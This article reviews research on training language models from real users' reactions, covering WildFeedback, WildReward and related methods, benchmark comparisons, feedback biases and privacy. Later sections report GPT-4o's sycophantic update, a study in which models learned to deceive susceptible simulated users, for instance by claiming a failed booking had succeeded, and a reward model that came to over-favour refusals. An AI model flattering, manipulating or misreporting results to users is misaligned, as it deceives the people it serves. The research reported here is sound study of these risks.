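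GPT-4 then summarised what these users wanted, for example "The user wants washing advice that is safe for wool." The conversation up to the criticised response became the prompt of a new preference pair. In the main version, the criticised response was the loser, and GPT-4 wrote the winner with the summary as an extra instruction. This produced 20,281 pairs. In the on-policy version, the model to be trained wrote both responses, the winner with the summary and the loser without it, and GPT-4 discarded pairs whose winner didn't fit the summary better than the loser did. This left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs, depending on the model. Because some users want harmful content, the model writing the winner also received an instruction to keep it safe in both versions.

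So the user never compares two responses. They reject one, and GPT-4 infers what they would have liked instead.

### Does it beat UltraFeedback?

Shi and colleagues trained three small open models on WildFeedback and, for comparison, on UltraFeedback's prompts, with GPT-4 choosing the winners among new responses. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, on 500 difficult technical questions called Arena-Hard, and on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions scored out of 10. Each cell gives the WildFeedback score, then the UltraFeedback score, and is in bold where UltraFeedback did better.

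| Model | Writer of the training responses | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | GPT-4 | 34.9 / 32.5 | **36.6 / 38.4** | 32.4 / 30.5 | 7.75 / 7.68 |
| Phi 3 | Phi 3 | 29.0 / 27.2 | 27.1 / 25.9 | 30.1 / 28.7 | 7.42 / 7.40 |
| Llama 3 | GPT-4 | 34.2 / 32.2 | **42.8 / 43.2** | 32.9 / 32.6 | 7.57 / 7.49 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 30.1 / 28.8 | **29.6 / 34.1** | 22.1 / 20.2 | 7.15 / 7.04 |
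| Qwen 2 | GPT-4 | **39.4 / 40.6** | 33.5 / 32.5 | 27.9 / 27.6 | **7.60 / 7.66** |
| Qwen 2 | Qwen 2 | 42.6 / 38.3 | 34.4 / 34.2 | 36.1 / 29.2 | 8.02 / 7.72 |

WildFeedback wins 19 of the 24 comparisons, so the paper's claim that it wins "consistently" is a slight exaggeration. Three of its five losses are in raw win rates and disappear after the length adjustment, probably because the UltraFeedback models wrote longer answers. Most of the gaps are only one or two points, about the size of the random error in tests with 500 or 805 questions. The clear exception is Qwen 2 trained on its own responses, which gained 4.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.9 on Arena-Hard.

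Training on either dataset produces most of the improvement. Phi 3 had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3% before training. Training on GPT-4's responses to UltraFeedback prompts added 8.2 points, and training on the WildFeedback version added 10.6.

Even the remaining advantage may not come from users' reactions. WildFeedback differs from UltraFeedback in its prompts as well as its preferences, and real multi-turn requests could help no matter who chose the winning responses. The GPT-4 version also pairs winning responses from GPT-4o with losing responses from the older models that WildChat's users were talking to, so a model could improve just by learning to write more like GPT-4o.

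Shi and colleagues also tested the models on 540 conversations from users who did not appear in the training data. Llama 3 trained on the GPT-4 version beat its UltraFeedback counterpart in 45.5% of cases and lost in 38.8%. When the judge, again GPT-4, was given a summary of what the user had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. This test somewhat favours WildFeedback, because GPT-4 produced the summaries in both the training and the test data.

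### Which of the four criticisms does it answer?

WildFeedback removes the cost of annotators, but the developer still has to pay to run an LLM on every conversation and still needs users. A company with a popular chatbot already has them, while WildChat's creators had to attract theirs by offering free access.

Learning from users' reactions doesn't remove subjectivity, because each complaint records one person's wishes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model judge whether complaints from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model accepted only 47.9% of them. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a legitimate complaint, but not every pasta recipe should be vegan.

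Shi and colleagues dealt with this problem only in their test set. They sorted the test prompts into 70 clusters and took from each the ten prompts whose users' wishes were most typical, then removed duplicates and nonsensical tasks. This is a sensible way to test for majority preferences, but it can't show what happens to users with unusual preferences. The training data also includes those users' complaints.

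Learning from users' own reactions addresses the criticism that annotators differ from users better than it addresses the others. When GPT-4 compared the pairs without the summaries, it often chose the model's default response over the one written for the user. GPT-4's own labels would therefore have differed from the preferences it inferred for the users.

But people and models other than the user are not very reliable judges of what the user wants. Third-party human evaluators who could see the summary agreed on which response was better, or on a tie, in 63% of cases, and GPT-4 agreed with people in 57%. The published kappas imply that chance agreement would be about 35%.

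The feedback loop also remains possible because the method relies on GPT-4. The method's weakest step is GPT-4's detection of complaints. On 50 conversations labelled by people, GPT-4's agreement with them (kappa) was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, only slightly below the people's agreement with one another, which was 0.70 and 0.54. When GPT-4 reported dissatisfaction, it was right 83% of the time, but it missed 52% of the messages that people had marked as dissatisfied. If it misses complaints at random, the dataset will only be smaller, but if it mostly misses polite or indirect ones, the dataset will over-represent blunt users.

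### The users who say nothing

Most users never react to a response in a way that anyone can interpret. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. When a user leaves without replying, nobody can tell from the logs whether they got a perfect answer or gave up.

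Users' reactions can mislead a developer if people complain about some faults more readily than others. Suppose 1,000 users get short answers and 200 of them want more detail, while another 1,000 get long answers and 500 of them want less. If 10% of the first group's dissatisfied users complain, but only 2% of the second group's do, the developer sees 20 complaints about short answers and 10 about long ones. A model trained on these complaints would learn to write longer answers, even though more users disliked the long ones. Data from more conversations would have the same bias and would make the apparent preference for long answers look more certain.

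Paid annotation doesn't have this fault, because an annotator has to judge every pair. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the bias and suggest collecting feedback from satisfied and neutral users too. Their data contains 27,711 dissatisfied messages and 8,186 satisfied ones.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a reaction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, from New York University, labelled a small sample of WildChat by hand and found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages (88%), compared with 18% in WildReward. Part of the difference is that the NYU researchers counted any rephrased request as negative feedback. They also counted questions asking for missing information as negative, whereas WildReward treats a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction. If the owner of the jumper asks "Which detergent should I use?", the NYU method may count the question as negative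 feedback, while WildReward may count it as positive.

### Do users' reactions improve training?

To find out whether the reactions themselves help, researchers have to remove them while keeping the prompts the same. Two studies did this and got different results.

The NYU researchers had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for responses that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after reading the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, to imitate 20,000 of the replacements.

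In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its own responses and then trained it by DPO to prefer the rewrites. They call this reinforcement learning from human interaction. To avoid training on GPT's output, they replaced WildChat's original responses with Llama's, so users' complaints were paired with responses those users had not seen. In one test, OpenAI's o3 predicted from a user's earlier conversations whether that user would prefer the new response to ChatGPT's original one.

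| Model and test | Before training | Rewrites made without the complaint | Rewrites made with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, o3 imitating the user | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Vicuna 7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
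| Mistral 7B, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The Vicuna and Mistral rows use WildChat data. WildBench consists of harder requests from real users, usually longer and more specific than those in MT-Bench. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores. On MT-Bench, it raised Vicuna's score and made no difference to Mistral's.

Jin and colleagues found that most of the gain came from training on rewrites of any kind. The complaints added nearly 6 points when o3 imitated the user, but almost nothing on the general benchmarks. This is plausible if complaints mainly teach a model what particular users want.

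The damage on WildBench probably comes from training on answers written with hindsight. Suppose a user asks how to get wine out of a jumper and then objects that it is cashmere. The replacement answer explains how to treat cashmere, and training pairs it with the original question, which never mentioned cashmere. The model learns to guess at things the user hasn't said. This may help with vague questions, but it hurts when the request already contains everything the model needs. The NYU researchers suggest a similar explanation but didn't test it.

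The rewrites in Jin and colleagues' study have the same problem, but Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard those that scored below the original response, along with other low-quality data. Without this filtering, the gain fell from about 23 points to 2.5 on the user-based test and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the standard benchmarks. Peng and colleagues list the reward model, Athene-RM-8B, among models typically trained on preference pairs. So the method still relies on annotated preference data to decide which user reactions to use.

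Ten human judges compared 50 responses each and preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, which supports the overall result. They did not compare the user-guided model with the one trained on from-scratch rewrites, so we can't tell from their votes what the complaints contributed.

The variety of users behind in-situ feedback does look like a solid advantage. With the amount of data held equal, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10, and Peng and colleagues got better reward models when they drew on ten times as many users. Conversation logs supply this variety without the cost of recruiting more annotators.

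### Were the earlier tests unfair to feedback?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback works well but that LLM judges fail to detect this benefit. They took 500 difficult questions, had a model insert one of four kinds of error into good answers, and simulated a user who pointed out the error and explained how to fix it. In one example, the model changed a database command so that it deleted every account, not just the inactive ones. Another model then revised each answer, with or without the user's comment.

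Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. Even a comment that only said the answer was wrong raised the success rate by 3 to 10 percentage points. The researchers then selected cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the corrected revision only 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, with ties counted as failures, and 80.9% of the time for Qwen3-8B, where the errors were easier.

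The likely reason is that a judge that can't detect an error also can't detect that someone has fixed it. This matters when evaluating feedback with an LLM judge, because feedback is most valuable on the errors that models miss. It also means that users can supply information that a model labelling its own responses could not.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker. In 1,000 of them, showing the model the user's complaint raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. But an LLM judged whether each issue was resolved, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. A model that is shown the complaint will also tend to write a revision that appears to address it, even when the user was wrong.

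Judge bias can explain only part of the NYU results. When the NYU researchers' reward model was given only the original LMSYS question, it scored the replacement written with the complaint above the one written from scratch 19% of the time. This rose to 48% when the model was also given the complaint, so the evaluation clearly mattered, but feedback still gave no advantage. The losses on WildBench came from new questions, which had no complaint for the judge to take into account. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train any model, although they expect their findings to hold for training.

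How much users' reactions help also depends on the strength of the rewriting model. Gemini 3 Flash fixed most errors unaided, leaving little for users to add, while Qwen3-8B needed users' feedback to fix them. As models improve, ordinary complaints about mistakes may therefore add less, and more of the value of users' reactions may come from information that only the user has.

### Learning without a rewrite or a judge

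Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing new responses altogether. They show the model the user's next message and check how this changes the probability it gives to each token of the original response. For token $y_i$ in a response to conversation $x$, followed by user message $o$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

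where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before that token. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that they had asked for YES or NO only. If the token after "YES" had a probability of 40% before the model saw the complaint and 2% afterwards, $A_i$ is about −3, and training makes that continuation less likely. "YES" itself may become more likely. According to their project page, Buening and colleagues found that irrelevant messages gave values near zero, so the method needs no separate step to detect feedback.

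Training on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback improved Qwen3-8B on all five benchmark scores, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts, and two Olmo models gained about a point on AlpacaEval 2. These gains are modest, though they required no reward model or preference labels. The study did not compare this method with training on UltraFeedback, so it isn't clear whether annotated data would have done better. The model also interprets users' reactions itself, so if it tends to give in when a user wrongly disputes a fact, that tendency will shape its training signal.

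Peng and colleagues instead built a reward model. They sorted WildChat reactions into five levels of satisfaction, dropped the neutral ones, and trained on the remaining 186,000 responses. On RM-Bench's hardest questions, which test whether a reward model can ignore style, their 8B model scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model they tested. On human preferences from another benchmark, it scored 62.5%, below the best conventional result of 64.6%. Their reward model started from a newer language model than most of its rivals did, so the user data may not explain its better resistance to style.

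Training Llama 3.1 8B with the reward model built from users' reactions raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while training it with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, raised the average to 60.4. This is good evidence that users' reactions can be used to train a useful reward model, at least after careful cleaning.

User reactions need careful cleaning because correcting even a small share of the labels can greatly change how a reward model judges refusals. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. The corrections raised their smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%. But they also made it favor refusals too much, lowering its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests from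 97.0% to 72.0%.

Praise can be just as misleading. The NYU researchers found that prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

### When approval becomes the reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model excessively agreeable. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI described the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

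The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably made the sycophancy worse. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to worsen it.

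The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. Users' approval therefore failed both as a training signal and as a check on the result.

OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published results without the thumbs-up data, so the episode doesn't show that this data alone made GPT-4o sycophantic. Annotated data can also reward agreement, although votes from Chatbot Arena suggest that people may reward it more when they judge responses to their own claims.

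More alarmingly, models may learn which users they can manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on the approval of simulated users, in settings including therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to deceive or manipulate users when this earned better ratings, for example by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded.

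This happened even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. The models learned to recognise those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Such a small group is enough because RLHF adjusts the response to each conversation separately. If manipulation raises a susceptible user's rating by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, training with $\beta$ at 0.1 can multiply the odds of a manipulative response to that user by $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20. The average rating over all users would rise by only 0.006, which a company would hardly notice.

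The simulation doesn't measure how many real people are susceptible, because the researchers built the susceptibility into their simulated users. It does show that a model can learn through training to identify such people, if they exist and their messages reveal their susceptibility. Further safety training, or filtering the training data with an LLM judge, helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

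The risk depends on which reactions a developer uses. If a user complains that a command deletes the wrong accounts, someone can check the claim. A thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased, which manipulation can achieve as well as a good answer can. WildReward counts follow-up questions as satisfaction, but a chatbot could also earn these by leaving its answers incomplete. Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of whichever user is in the conversation. This helps when the user wants shorter answers but is dangerous when the user wants encouragement to stop taking their medication.

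### Privacy and consent

Annotators know that their work will train a model, and they usually judge somebody else's prompts. Users, however, may paste in a contract, a medical result or a message from a friend who hasn't consented to its use. WildChat's users consented to publication. Its creators scrambled their IP addresses and used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details in several languages. Shi and colleagues note that the scrambled addresses and browser details could still let researchers link conversations from the same person.

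Some of the methods depend on such links. Jin and colleagues grouped WildChat's conversations by user and had a language model write a profile of each person's preferences. Combining many conversations can reveal more than any one of them, so a developer who wants to personalise a chatbot should ask for consent to the profile as well as to the use of the messages. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, so asking adds another selection bias to the one created by users who don't react.
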